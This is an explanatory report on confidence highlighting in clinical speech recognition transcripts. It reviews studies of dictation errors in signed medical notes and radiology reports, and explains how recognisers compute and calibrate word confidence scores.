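# Confidence highlighting of speech recognition transcripts in clinical dictation

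## How a dictated clinical note is made and corrected

Confidence highlighting shows an editor which words in a machine-made transcript are most likely to be wrong. A speech recogniser, the software that turns recorded speech into text, can score each word by how likely it is to be right. An editing program can then mark the words with low scores by colouring, underlining or shading them.

Confidence highlighting seems well suited to medicine. Doctors dictate many of their notes, someone has to correct each transcript before it enters the patient's record, and a wrong drug name or a missing "no" can matter. How much highlighting could help depends on who corrects the transcript and whether that person can still hear the recording, and hospitals have changed their practice on both.

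### From typing to editing

Before hospitals had usable speech recognisers, a medical transcriptionist played the doctor's recording and typed all of it. Recognisers turned that job into editing. *Speech Recognition Best Practices* (2016), a white paper from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), which represents transcriptionists, describes the new skill as weighing "what the eyes see against what the ears hear". Employers often assumed that output would double quickly, and pay rates reflected this. AHDI's guidance page *Speech Recognition Technology* warns that editing often pays less per line than typing, and that an editor paid half the typing rate must edit twice as many lines to earn the same. Transcriptionists therefore had a strong reason to work fast through text that mostly looked fine.

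Hospitals also hoped to do without transcriptionists. Chavis (2012), in *Method Matters*, quoted a physician assistant and transcriptionist who thought everyone was moving to editing drafts produced by a recogniser, but that most organisations would rather have doctors dictate and correct their own text, because this could eliminate much of the transcription work. Chapman (2013), in *The Case for a ‘Front-End’ Alignment*, reported that a growing number of doctors were correcting their own text. Zhou (2019), in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report of a four-year project at two American health systems, reported that this had become the main way of using a recogniser at both. Some places still use human editors. Microsoft's *Send to Editor* describes a setting in current radiology software that lets a radiologist send a report to an editor, if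 the hospital has switched it on.

### One sentence through back-end dictation

In back-end dictation, a transcriptionist corrects the recogniser's text before the clinician reviews and signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) traced 217 notes from 144 doctors through every stage of this process.

A doctor dictated "Oxycodone 5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain", an order for an opioid painkiller to be taken by mouth every four hours as needed ("PRN"). The system stored the recording, and the recogniser later produced the draft "Oxycodone 5 mg oral q4h for pain". Omitting "PRN" changed the order from as-needed use to a fixed schedule.

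The draft went next to a transcriptionist, who had the recording and was supposed to check the text against it. AHDI's guidance is that the editor must listen to the recording while proofreading. The word was audible, but the transcriptionist left the sentence unchanged.

Across the 217 notes, the edited text went back to the doctor a median of about one hour after dictation, and the doctor took a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes more to sign it. One note went unsigned for 146 days. Other users of the record could read the unsigned text in the meantime. By the time of signing, the doctor had a tidy document, some knowledge of the patient, and whatever they remembered of the previous day's dictation. The signed note also lacked the "PRN".

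Some doctors may not have known to look for a recogniser's errors, because they thought a person had typed the note. In *Dress Rehearsals Key to Speech Rec Success*, Chapman (2015) interviewed a hospital records manager who had introduced back-end recognition and told doctors about it only if they asked.

When transcriptionists can't make out the audio, they mark the spot with a blank, typically typed as "??__??", for the doctor to fill in. Although these blanks can't be mistaken for finished prose, Zhou and colleagues found that they remained in 16 of the signed notes.

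A signed note can also differ from the recording for good reasons. Transcriptionists made stylistic changes to 180 of the 217 notes, and doctors added information to 59 and removed some from 37 before signing. Anyone counting errors has to separate these changes from mistakes, which a simple comparison of the signed note with the audio can't do.

### The same sentence in front-end dictation

In front-end dictation, the clinician dictates straight into the record and corrects the text personally. The oxycodone line would appear on the screen moments after the doctor spoke it, and no one else would check it before it entered the record. If "PRN" were missing, the doctor would have to notice while dictating or when rereading the text before saving.

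A recording may exist, but often not for long. Nuance's *About Playback* (2021), a help page for the dictation program Dragon, says that the clinician can replay a dictation while correcting it, but that the program discards the recording when it closes unless the clinician dictated into a supported word processor and saved the document. Microsoft's *Deferred correction* explains that in a related product, playback is off by default for the dictating author, and dictating over a passage replaces its original audio. The clinician therefore works largely from memory here too. That memory is much fresher than in back-end dictation, but it is partly a memory of what the clinician meant to say. An interviewee in the trade article *Technology will increase value of transcriptionists* said that some doctors skip the review because they think they said what they intended and so assume the document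 is right.

Editing also takes time that doctors did not previously spend. A radiologist in Chapman's 2015 article complained of having to dictate and then "edit and correct the record, too". About a fifth of the clinicians in Zhou's survey estimated that they spent at least a quarter of their documentation time editing.

In a hybrid workflow that Microsoft documents as deferred correction, the author dictates with live recognition, a transcriptionist later corrects the text against the audio, and the author reads it again and signs it. The transcriptionist can slow the recording to half speed or jump back through it. If the author deleted words with the keyboard, they remain in the audio, and the transcriptionist may put them back. Missed errors can also make later recognition worse, because the system adapts to each author's speech partly from the saved text.

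### Three kinds of error, and a rate

Researchers sort recognition errors by comparing the transcript with a careful record of what the speaker said. The examples here come from Zhou and colleagues.

- A substitution puts one word in place of another: a "17-year-old" patient becomes a "70-year-old".
- An insertion adds a word: "There is distal biliary obstruction" becomes "There is no distal biliary obstruction".
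- A deletion drops a word that the speaker said, as with the lost "PRN".

The usual summary is the word error rate. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical records, define it by these same three errors, relative to a reference transcript. As a formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words actually spoken

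The oxycodone sentence has eight spoken words, if "q4h" counts as one. The recogniser deleted one and got the other seven right, so the word error rate is (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 8, or 12.5%. If it had also written "15" instead of "5", the rate would have been 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

The error rate gives every word the same weight. Dropping "oral" would also have scored 12.5%, but would probably have done less harm than dropping "PRN". Zhou and colleagues therefore had two doctors separately judge which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect care. Their overall error rate uses the same formula but can count several consecutive dropped or added words as one error, so it may differ from a strict word-by-word count.

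### Why the errors are hard to see

Typing errors often produce strings that are not words. One transcriptionist in the 2018 study typed "hom" for "him", which any spelling checker would catch. A speech recogniser picks its output from a fixed dictionary, so its mistakes are correctly spelled words, which a spelling checker won't catch.

Some of these errors look odd at once. Zhou gives the example "There is no facial Miami", where the doctor had said "hypomimia", a loss of facial expression. Others fit their sentence. "She is on lasix" (a diuretic) is ordinary in a medical note, and only the rest of the document, which concerns a patient with bipolar disorder, suggests that the drug should have been lithium. The error in the oxycodone order is harder still to spot, because a fixed schedule of painkillers is plausible and the text contains no wrong word.

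Listening to the dictation helps, but it can also make editors miss errors. AHDI warns that the brain can be "tricked" into thinking the eye has seen what the ear has heard, which it attributes to editors no longer typing the words themselves. This warning comes from professional experience rather than an experiment, but it would explain how a transcriptionist could hear "PRN" and not notice that it was missing from the screen.

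Doctors seem to miss errors in small words most easily. When ten doctors dictated fictional notes for Zhou's project, they corrected several garbled medical terms but left 26 recogniser errors uncorrected, all involving non-medical language such as pronouns, articles and negation. Independent audits also often found more errors than users had perceived, according to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of studies across clinical settings.

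### Scores, thresholds and what they catch

Marking words is meant to help the editor find errors that spelling does not reveal. The recogniser gives each word a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of how likely the word is to be right. The editing program marks words that score below a set threshold.

Suppose a doctor says "The patient has a groin mass and denies any fever", and the recogniser gets two of the ten words wrong. ("Grown mass" is a real error, which Zhou and colleagues found in a signed note. The scores are invented.)

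| Spoken | The | patient | has | a | groin | mass | and | denies | any | fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The | patient | **had** | a | **grown** | mass | and | denies | any | fever |
| Score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the program marks "grown", which is an error, and "denies", which is correct. The editor checks "denies" unnecessarily, and the program does not mark the other error, "had". Precision, the share of marked words that are errors, is 50%. Recall, the share of errors that the program marks, is also 50%.

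Raising the threshold to 0.85 also highlights "had", "mass" and "any", so half the sentence is now coloured. Recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to 40%. Every threshold involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, unless the scores separate right words from wrong ones perfectly.

The program can't highlight a word the recogniser left out, because a missing word has no confidence score and no text to colour. If the recogniser had also dropped "no" or "PRN", that error would count against recall at any threshold. A low score on a neighbouring word might, by luck, draw the editor's eye to the right spot.

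### Notes that nobody dictated

Newer systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, to help produce the document. An ambient scribe records and transcribes the consultation, and a language model drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that this draft is the product of several stages, not a direct record of the encounter. O'Kane and colleagues note that whether anyone can go back to the audio depends on the product.

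A language model writes a chart summary by condensing documents already in a patient's record, so readers check it against those documents rather than a recording. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten doctors who tried one such tool mentioned missing information 46 times in their comments and invented or wrong information five times.

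A hospital considering marking doubtful words in transcripts would want to know how many errors remain in signed notes, and which ones. It would also want to know whether marking helped people in studies correct more errors or work faster, and how much of this applies to text written by a language model. The error counts come from clinicians and transcriptionists, mostly working on real notes, while the controlled trials of marking recruited students and general transcribers.

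## Errors that remain in signed notes

Zhou and colleagues, whose 217 notes supplied the oxycodone example, made the most informative count of errors in signed notes. They had the recordings, so they could compare each version of a note with what the doctor had said. Researchers who studied front-end dictation mostly worked from the finished text, so their figures need more interpretation.

### Three versions of 217 notes

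The 144 doctors dictated the notes in 2016 at two American health systems, one based in Boston and one in Colorado. Both used the same back-end system from Nuance. The sample consisted of 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operative notes. The recordings averaged 507 words.

For each note, a pharmacy or medical student typed a reference transcript while playing the audio repeatedly at different speeds, with the transcriptionist's version to hand. If the audio was unclear, the team could consult the patient's record, where a medication list, for instance, might clarify a half-audible drug order. A computational linguist and a medical student then looked for errors in the recogniser's draft, the transcriptionist's edit and the signed note. There is a small risk that words the transcriptionist misheard were carried into the reference and so not counted as errors.

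| | Recogniser's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 209 (96.3%) | 126 (58.1%) | 92 (42.4%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |

(The paper also prints 129 notes with errors after transcription, and 239 errors in the office notes at that stage. Its percentages and subtotals only work with 126 and 128.)

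Transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors in the drafts and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The signing doctors then cut the remaining errors from 461 to 328, a reduction of 29%, and the clinically significant ones from 41 to 21, a reduction of 49%. These are net figures, because editing a note can also introduce errors. The doctors' net reduction of 133 could mean, for example, that they fixed 150 errors and introduced 17.

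The 29% is also an average across note types with very different results. Doctors removed 59% of the errors in office notes (from 128 to 53), but only 19% in operative notes and 16% in discharge summaries. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the gap.

Doctors caught three in ten of the errors left after someone with the recording had corrected the draft. Most of the easy errors were already gone, so this rate is not a fair measure of how well doctors catch errors in general. A doctor using front-end dictation sees the raw draft, which in this study held nearly 38 errors per note, many of them obvious nonsense.

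Some doctors signed notes that still contained the blank "??__??", which is easy to notice, so they can't have read those notes closely. In three places, the missing word was clinically significant. The researchers searched later records for signs that these gaps had carried over and found none.

Some kinds of error were removed more often than others. Drug errors fell from 186 in the drafts to 15 after transcription and 6 in the signed notes. Missing words rose from 35% of all errors to 41% in the signed notes (133 of 328), and a program has no way to colour them. About three-quarters of the errors in the signed notes involved ordinary English rather than clinical information, but this category includes pronouns and negations, so some of them could still have reversed the meaning of a sentence.

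### How complete the count is

Zhou and colleagues report that the two annotators independently examined 33 of the 651 versions, and that each missed 21.7% of the errors the other found. The annotators found 329 errors in total but agreed on only 171, which suggests a somewhat higher average miss rate of between 24% and 32%, depending on how the misses were split between them. About four-fifths of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words.

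The 0.3% is therefore probably too low, although most of the errors it leaves out are likely to be trivial. The count of clinically significant errors depends on the judgment of two doctors, who agreed 85.7% of the time before they discussed their differences. The signed notes had only 21 such errors, so a few decisions either way would change the figure noticeably.

At face value, 21 errors in 110,180 words is about one error per ten notes. The study did not check whether these errors harmed any patients.

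An earlier study by some of the same researchers found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes. Dictated notes that a transcriptionist and a doctor had reviewed had roughly as many errors per 100 words as typed ones.

### When the clinician is the only editor

The best-known error figures for front-end dictation come from emergency departments and radiology, and most are the share of documents that contain an error.

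*Is Speech Recognition Viable in the ED?* (Knudson, 2017) describes a study of 100 emergency notes that doctors dictated in the first half of 2012. Foster Goss and colleagues found 128 errors in all. At least one error appeared in 71% of the notes, and 15% had an error that the researchers considered critical, meaning that it could have affected decisions about care. Scott Weiner, one of the researchers, told Knudson that a reader could work out most of the errors from context. Others she interviewed pointed out that the study covered one hospital, one vendor and only native speakers of English, and that the software was already several years old.

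A far larger sample comes from radiology. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, by Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, describes a quality-control programme at the Mayo Clinic in which 13 transcriptionists proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports every month from 2011 to 2014. Of 213,977 reports by 147 radiologists, 20,759 (9.7%) contained an error. The error was "material" in 3,992 reports, which is 1.9% of the total and about one in five of those with errors.

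These figures are hard to interpret, despite the size of the sample, because the paper defines a material error in two ways. In the abstract, an error is material if the transcriptionist believed that it altered the interpretation of the report. In the methods, it is material if the transcriptionist could not readily tell what the radiologist meant. The two definitions can conflict. If a recogniser drops the "no" from "no intracranial haemorrhage", the error is material under the first definition because it changes the interpretation, but not under the second because the sentence is still clear.

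The 9.7% also includes many reports whose worst error did not come from speech recognition. Ringler and colleagues classified each report by its worst error, which was a spelling error in 10,151 of the faulty reports, nearly half. Recognisers don't misspell words, and the researchers took these errors as a sign that many radiologists preferred typing to dictating.

Two other studies compared reports produced by speech recognition with reports typed by a transcriptionist. Yee's *Study* summarised one by Sarah Basma and colleagues on breast imaging in Toronto. They found major errors, defined as those that affected understanding of the report, in 23% of 308 recognised reports and 4% of 307 typed ones. The recognised reports contained 85 major errors, including 22 substituted words, 18 added words and 10 omitted words. In two cases, a "no" was wrongly added or left out.

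In *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015) checked 300 speech-recognised and 300 typed reports from a Cape Town hospital. They found errors in 25.6% of the recognised reports and 9.3% of the typed ones, and clinically significant errors in 9.6% and 2.3% respectively. The hospital had been using the recogniser for only six weeks, so inexperience might have explained the gap. But when the researchers repeated the check four years later, 24.3% of the recognised reports still had errors. The hospital had not changed the software in the meantime, so the result is evidence about practice with one recogniser, not about whether recognisers had improved.

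Neither comparison was a randomised trial. Radiologists in Cape Town could choose their method, and those who chose speech recognition may have differed from the others in carefulness or workload. The gap is still large in both hospitals, and it fits with what Zhou's transcriptionists achieved.

Most radiologists in one survey underestimated how often their department's reports contained errors. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* describes how Leslie Quint and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined reports on CT scans, mostly of patients with known or suspected cancer. They found potentially confusing errors in 59 reports, or 22% according to the article. Of the 88 radiologists who answered the survey, 55 had put the department's rate at 10% or lower, and only eight chose the range of 20% to 30%. Long cancer reports may offer more chances for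 error than the average report, but one colleague who checked 100 randomly selected reports of his own found significant errors in 25% of them.

### Speaking against typing

*Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) reports a controlled experiment that compared dictation with typing. It was run twice, in 2015 and 2016, each time with 35 emergency clinicians in Sydney. The clinicians performed set tasks in a commercial record system, such as entering a diagnosis or writing a discharge note, sometimes by speech and sometimes with keyboard and mouse, in random order.

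Excluding typing slips, the first round produced 138 errors with speech and 32 with the keyboard. The team then updated the software, repaired faults in the link between the recogniser and the record system, and switched on a spelling checker. The second round produced 137 errors with speech and 26 with the keyboard. Errors that could have caused major harm fell from 50 to 43 with speech and from 13 to 9 with the keyboard. Complex tasks also took 17% longer with speech than with the keyboard in the second round.

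Typographical errors, by contrast, fell from 465 to 150. The team had changed several things at once, so the spelling checker can't be credited with the whole drop, but the pattern is what one would expect from a tool that can't catch a wrong word if it is spelled correctly.

In the first round of the Sydney experiment, Hodgson and colleagues counted some misrecognitions that the clinician went on to correct, so the experiment does not measure what remains in a finished note. They also counted errors such as opening the wrong patient's record and putting data in the wrong field. In the second round, they traced 98 of the speech errors at least partly to the software or its integration with the record. The experiment is good evidence that dictating into a record system led to more mistakes than typing did, but rather weak evidence about proofreading.

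### Why the rates disagree

| Study | Documents | With any error | With a serious error | What made an error serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 217 notes, after a transcriptionist and a doctor | 42.4% | 7.8% | Could plausibly change the interpretation and affect care |
| Goss's study, in Knudson | 100 emergency notes | 71% | 15% | Could affect decisions about care |
| Ringler and colleagues | 213,977 radiology reports | 9.7% | 1.9% | Altered or obscured the meaning |
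| Basma's study, in Yee | 308 breast imaging reports | – | 23% | Affected the understanding of the report |
| Quint's study, in AuntMinnie | About 260 CT reports | – | 22% | Could convey wrong or confusing information |
| du Toit and colleagues | 300 radiology reports | 25.6% | 9.6% | Unclear to clinicians, or could affect management |

The signed notes in Zhou's study had 0.3 errors per 100 words, but 42.4% of the notes contained at least one error. A typical note had about 500 words, so errors averaged 1.5 per note. If the errors had been distributed randomly, about 78% of the notes would have contained at least one. The actual share was much lower because the errors clustered in some notes.

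Confusing the share of notes that contain errors with the word error rate can make a recogniser look far worse than it is. The 2026 review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* lists the 71% from emergency notes as a word error rate, next to Zhou's 7.4%. A recogniser that got 71% of words wrong would be useless, but the emergency notes averaged 1.3 errors each, slightly fewer than Zhou's signed notes.

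Researchers also differ on what to count. Basma's team included punctuation among the major errors, and it made up 11 of the 85. Ringler's transcriptionists ignored punctuation. The error rate also depends on whether trivial errors are counted or only major ones. HealthExec's *AJR*, another report on Basma's study, led with the finding that half of the reports contained errors, then noted that nearly a quarter contained major errors.

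Access to the recording probably matters most. A proofreader who has only the text can catch "Calcified haematoma in the right frontal lobe consistent with.", an example from du Toit and colleagues, because the sentence is unfinished, but they can't catch a plausible sentence that the radiologist never said. Audits of the text alone therefore miss the errors that are also hardest for an editor to spot, so their totals are best read as minimums. Quint's team partly avoided this problem by checking the reports alongside the scans, which could show that left and right had been confused.

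Report length also affects the error rate. Ringler and colleagues found that the odds of an error were 3.7 times as high in reports on cross-sectional scans such as CT as in reports on plain X-rays, and they suspected that the longer text was one reason. Length alone could explain part of the gap between their 9.7% average across all types of examination and the rates for CT or breast MRI.

### Corrections and new writing

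*Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2018) shows that it would be a serious mistake to treat every difference between the recogniser's draft and the signed note as a correction. The study covered 649 progress notes by nine hospital doctors in Seattle, who dictated into a portable device on their rounds and later edited the recogniser's text at a workstation, without a transcriptionist.

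Forty percent of the words in the final notes were not in the draft. Anyone using the final note as the reference transcript would conclude that the recogniser got at least 40% of the words wrong.

The researchers sorted changes by length, treating those of up to four words as possible corrections and longer ones as new writing. They chose this cutoff because, in a small side test where two doctors read out prepared notes, 98% of the recogniser's errors ran to four words or fewer (counting punctuation marks and line breaks as words). Short changes contributed 6% of the words in the final notes and longer ones 34%. Much of the longer material was assessments, plans and test results, and three of the doctors pasted in a good deal of it from the previous day's note.

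The rule is crude, since it classed a doctor's addition of "No nausea or vomiting" as a short change even though it recorded a new finding. Of the short changes, 44% altered only punctuation. After excluding formatting and similar edits, Lybarger and colleagues estimated that changes affecting accuracy involved about 22 words per dictated note, or 3%.

That 3% covers errors that the doctors noticed. The hospital did not keep the recordings, so errors that doctors overlooked can't be distinguished from correct words in this data. Zhou's 0.3% covers only errors that people left in place, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

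The division is still useful for designing an editing program. Short changes made up 81% of the places the doctors edited, and the researchers thought that searching for them might be an important source of frustration. Marking could conceivably shorten the search, but it would not reduce the time a doctor spends writing a treatment plan. Doctors' edits to drafts by ambient scribes present the same difficulty because they also mix corrections with new material.

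### Ten radiologists on film

Error counts do little to explain how errors go uncorrected. For *That Would Have Been Bad* (2025), Clark, Owen and colleagues filmed ten radiologists in Wales, five consultants and five trainees, and recorded their screens while each dictated reports on real, anonymised scans for half an hour. The radiologists used a Nuance recogniser and knew that the reports would not affect any patient's care.

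One radiologist dictated a chest CT report for more than four minutes, then spent about a minute proofreading it and found seven mistakes. One was a missing "no" in a statement about lymphadenopathy, a disorder of the lymph nodes that can be a sign of cancer. The radiologist restored the word, but the patient might have gone for unnecessary tests if the error had remained.

All ten radiologists read the report through at the end. Some also glanced at the text whenever they paused, and did so more often after the recogniser had made mistakes. Glancing at the text took their eyes off the scan. One radiologist preferred to concentrate on the scan while speaking, knowing that the text would need fixing afterwards.

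In the ten sessions, the radiologists made just under 220 corrections and left 25 errors. Eight of the ten radiologists left at least one. The number they left had little to do with how many mistakes the recogniser made. It made 42 for one participant, who overlooked one, and 18 for another, who overlooked ten. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that the proofreader matters as much as the software. The room was also quieter than a real reporting room, where phones ring and colleagues ask for advice.

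The participants worried most about errors that made sense. The recogniser repeatedly produced "8 electricians" for "atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung), which was easy to find, but "mildly" in place of "markedly" was harder to notice and remained in one of the finished reports. They considered the confusion of "no" with "known" the most frequent and dangerous error of this kind. The 2026 review describes a similar error elsewhere in radiology, "one" in place of "none".

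Proofreading straight after dictation may make errors easier to miss. du Toit and colleagues mention a "recency" effect, in which people are less likely to detect errors on immediate review, and Basma's team relayed a suggestion to wait six to 24 hours. The doctors in Zhou's study typically waited most of a day and still signed notes with most of the remaining errors in them. Because a transcriptionist had already missed these errors, the result doesn't refute the idea, but it gives little reason to expect much from delay alone.

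### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Most of these counts come from recognisers that are now at least ten years old, and newer ones can have much lower raw error rates. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026), which compared models on German medical-history interviews, found that the best current models had word error rates in the low single digits in some cases. Smaller and older open models did much worse. O'Kane and colleagues put the error rate of professional human transcription at around 6%.

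Error rates still depend heavily on the recording, the vocabulary and the set-up. The 2026 review cites word error rates from 0.1% in controlled dictation to more than 50% in conversations with several speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* reports that the recogniser Whisper got 34.4% of characters wrong on average across 125 recordings. When the researchers gave it a short message about the context, the rate on the same recordings fell to 6.6%. *MedASR* (2026), which introduces a recogniser built for medical dictation, notes that general models do well on standard tests but often struggle with dense terminology and the fast pace of clinical speech.

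Some newer recognisers also invent text, an error that barely features in the older counts. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* compared ten systems and found invented text in 57 (28.5%) of the transcripts by one version of Whisper. Of the other nine systems, eight invented nothing and one invented text once. GPT-4o Transcribe, a recogniser from OpenAI, was among those eight, and its transcripts were also closer to the reference wording than those of Dragon Medical One, a long-established dictation product. The problem therefore depends on the model, and a hospital can't infer it from the age of the technology.

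A low overall word error rate can hide errors in important words such as medical terms. *MedWER* (2026), which proposes scoring medical terms separately, reports that they make up only 2.7% of the words in one widely available set of mock consultations. A recogniser that got all of them wrong but made no other mistakes would have a word error rate of around 3%. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* also uses a separate error rate for words from a standard clinical vocabulary.

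A list of medical terms would still leave out words like "no". Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, therefore asked clinicians to compare speech recognition transcripts of consultations with what people had actually said, and to judge the clinical impact of each discrepancy. Zhou's two doctors did a similar task, but the clinicians in this study worked on raw transcripts of conversation.

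These newer tests measure only the draft, whereas Zhou followed the text through editing to the signed note. A cleaner draft should produce a cleaner signed note, but editors may read less carefully when the text is nearly always right. The number of errors in signed notes could now be well below the older figures, but these tests cannot measure it.

### No record of what editors saw

None of the studies of signed notes and reports describes editors working with words marked by confidence score. Zhou and colleagues name the dictation system and give the time each stage took, but don't say what the transcriptionists saw on their screens. Lybarger and colleagues mention automatic flagging of likely errors only as an idea for future work. The accounts of the emergency, breast imaging and Michigan studies don't mention marks either.

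Clark and colleagues recorded the radiologists' screens, which showed some words underlined in red. A spelling checker had flagged medical terms that the recogniser got right but that were missing from the checker's dictionary. The radiologists mostly ignored the underlining. Their reaction illustrates the risk of false alarms, but it is not a test of confidence marking, because a spelling checker does not use the recogniser's confidence.

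It is unclear whether any of Zhou's transcriptionists had marks on their screens, so marking can't be credited with the fall in the error rate from 7.4% to 0.4% or blamed for the 21 clinically significant errors in the signed notes. Separating the effect of the marks from that of the editor would require an experiment in which people correct comparable transcripts with and without marks.

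## How recognisers score their own words, and how many errors the scores find

Highlighting low-scoring words can help an editor only if those words are mostly wrong. Older recognisers computed their scores by comparing whole competing transcripts, which could indicate that a word might be missing. Most current recognisers score each piece of text as they produce it, so a word they leave out gets no score.

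### Scores from competing transcripts

Older recognisers kept many possible transcripts of a recording in a network, the word lattice. Each path through the lattice is one transcript. Its probability depends on how well the words match the sound and how plausible they are as a sequence. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, showed how to turn the lattice into a simpler structure, a word confusion network:

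1. The program removes very unlikely words (in their experiments, those with a probability below one in a thousand).
2. It merges copies of the same word that overlap in time.
3. It groups different words that compete for the same place, using their position in the lattice and how alike they sound.
4. It gives each word the total probability of all the transcripts that have it in that place. This total is the word's confidence score.
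5. If the scores in a group add up to less than 1, the remainder goes to the option that nothing was said there.

Suppose a doctor says "has no groin mass" and the recogniser keeps five transcripts, with these invented probabilities:

| Transcript | Probability |
|---|---|
| has grown mass | 0.40 |
| has no groin mass | 0.25 |
| has groin mass | 0.20 |
| had no groin mass | 0.10 |
| had grown mass | 0.05 |

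"Groin" appears in the second, third and fourth transcripts, so its score is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. The same addition for every word gives four groups:

| First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| has 0.85 | (nothing) 0.65 | groin 0.55 | mass 1.00 |
| had 0.15 | no 0.35 | grown 0.45 | |

The recogniser outputs the best option in each group, which produces "has groin mass". This is better than the most probable single transcript, "has grown mass", but it still lacks the "no".

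The network contains a clue to the missing word, because "nothing" scored only 0.65 in that position. With a threshold of 0.70, an editing program could mark the gap after "has", though it would also mark the correct word "groin". Vertanen (2009), in *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition*, built a program that marked gaps in this way, and pointed out that methods which score only the words in the final transcript can't. The clue exists only if the missing word appears in at least one of the recogniser's candidate transcripts. If none of the five had contained "no", the program would not have marked the gap.

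Mangu and colleagues tested the method on telephone conversations, where it lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3%. Even with this many errors, the groups helped to identify which words were likely to be right. A quarter of the groups had a single candidate, which was right 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the higher-scoring one was right 90% of the time. But when the two best candidates in a group had similar scores, choosing the higher-scoring one was little better than picking at random.

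Scores from a lattice tend to be too high because the lattice holds only some of the word sequences a person could have said, and the method divides all the probability among those. *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ragni, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual remedy, a second model that learns from recordings with known transcripts how to adjust the scores.

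Vertanen and Kristensson's *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* gives a rough idea of how well these scores found errors in dictation. Sixteen people read out short newswire passages, and the recogniser had a word error rate of 8.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, the paper reports 3.4% for errors with no visible mark and 7.7% for correct words that were visibly marked, but it doesn't state what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all words, the marks caught about 60% of the errors, counting missing words as errors, and about 40% of the marks were on errors.

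### Scores from a softmax

An end-to-end recogniser uses one neural network to turn sound into text. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) explain why the older method is impractical for a common type of these recognisers in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*. The network produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. Two transcripts that differ early on therefore can't share a path later, as they would in a lattice, and adding up probabilities over all the alternatives would take too much computation.

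The cheap substitute is the probability that the network computes anyway when it chooses a token. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a function called the softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

confidence of a token = exp(its raw score) ÷ sum of exp(raw score) over the whole vocabulary

Take the radiologist whose "markedly" became "mildly". Suppose that only three tokens have a realistic chance, with invented raw scores:

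| Candidate | Raw score | Softmax | Softmax after halving the raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| mildly | 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| markedly | 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| mainly | 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The recogniser outputs "mildly" with a confidence of 0.84, which many thresholds would let through. (The last column comes up again below.)

Long or rare words usually consist of several tokens, so developers have to choose how to combine the tokens' scores. If "hypomimia" consists of three tokens scored 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99, the mean is 0.85 and the minimum is 0.60. A program that marks words scoring below 0.70 would mark this one if it used the minimum, but not if it used the mean. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) uses the mean. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that the minimum worked better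 for Whisper's softmax scores. The minimum also seems more cautious for medical terms, because one wrong syllable can name a different drug.

### Why the scores run too high

Scores are well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 words scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large modern networks for classifying images and documents are often poorly calibrated. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability, so even when the network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can push those probabilities closer to 1. Larger networks have more capacity to do this. On new examples, the network's accuracy doesn't rise to match the higher probabilities.

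Li and colleagues explain that a speech recogniser's network usually receives the correct preceding text during training, but in use it receives its own output, including mistakes. It is therefore uncertain how far its probabilities can be trusted after a mistake. When they kept only the utterances that scored above a threshold, an older recogniser's error rate fell steadily as they raised the threshold. The error rate of an end-to-end recogniser with similar accuracy rose sharply at the highest thresholds, because some badly wrong utterances had very high scores.

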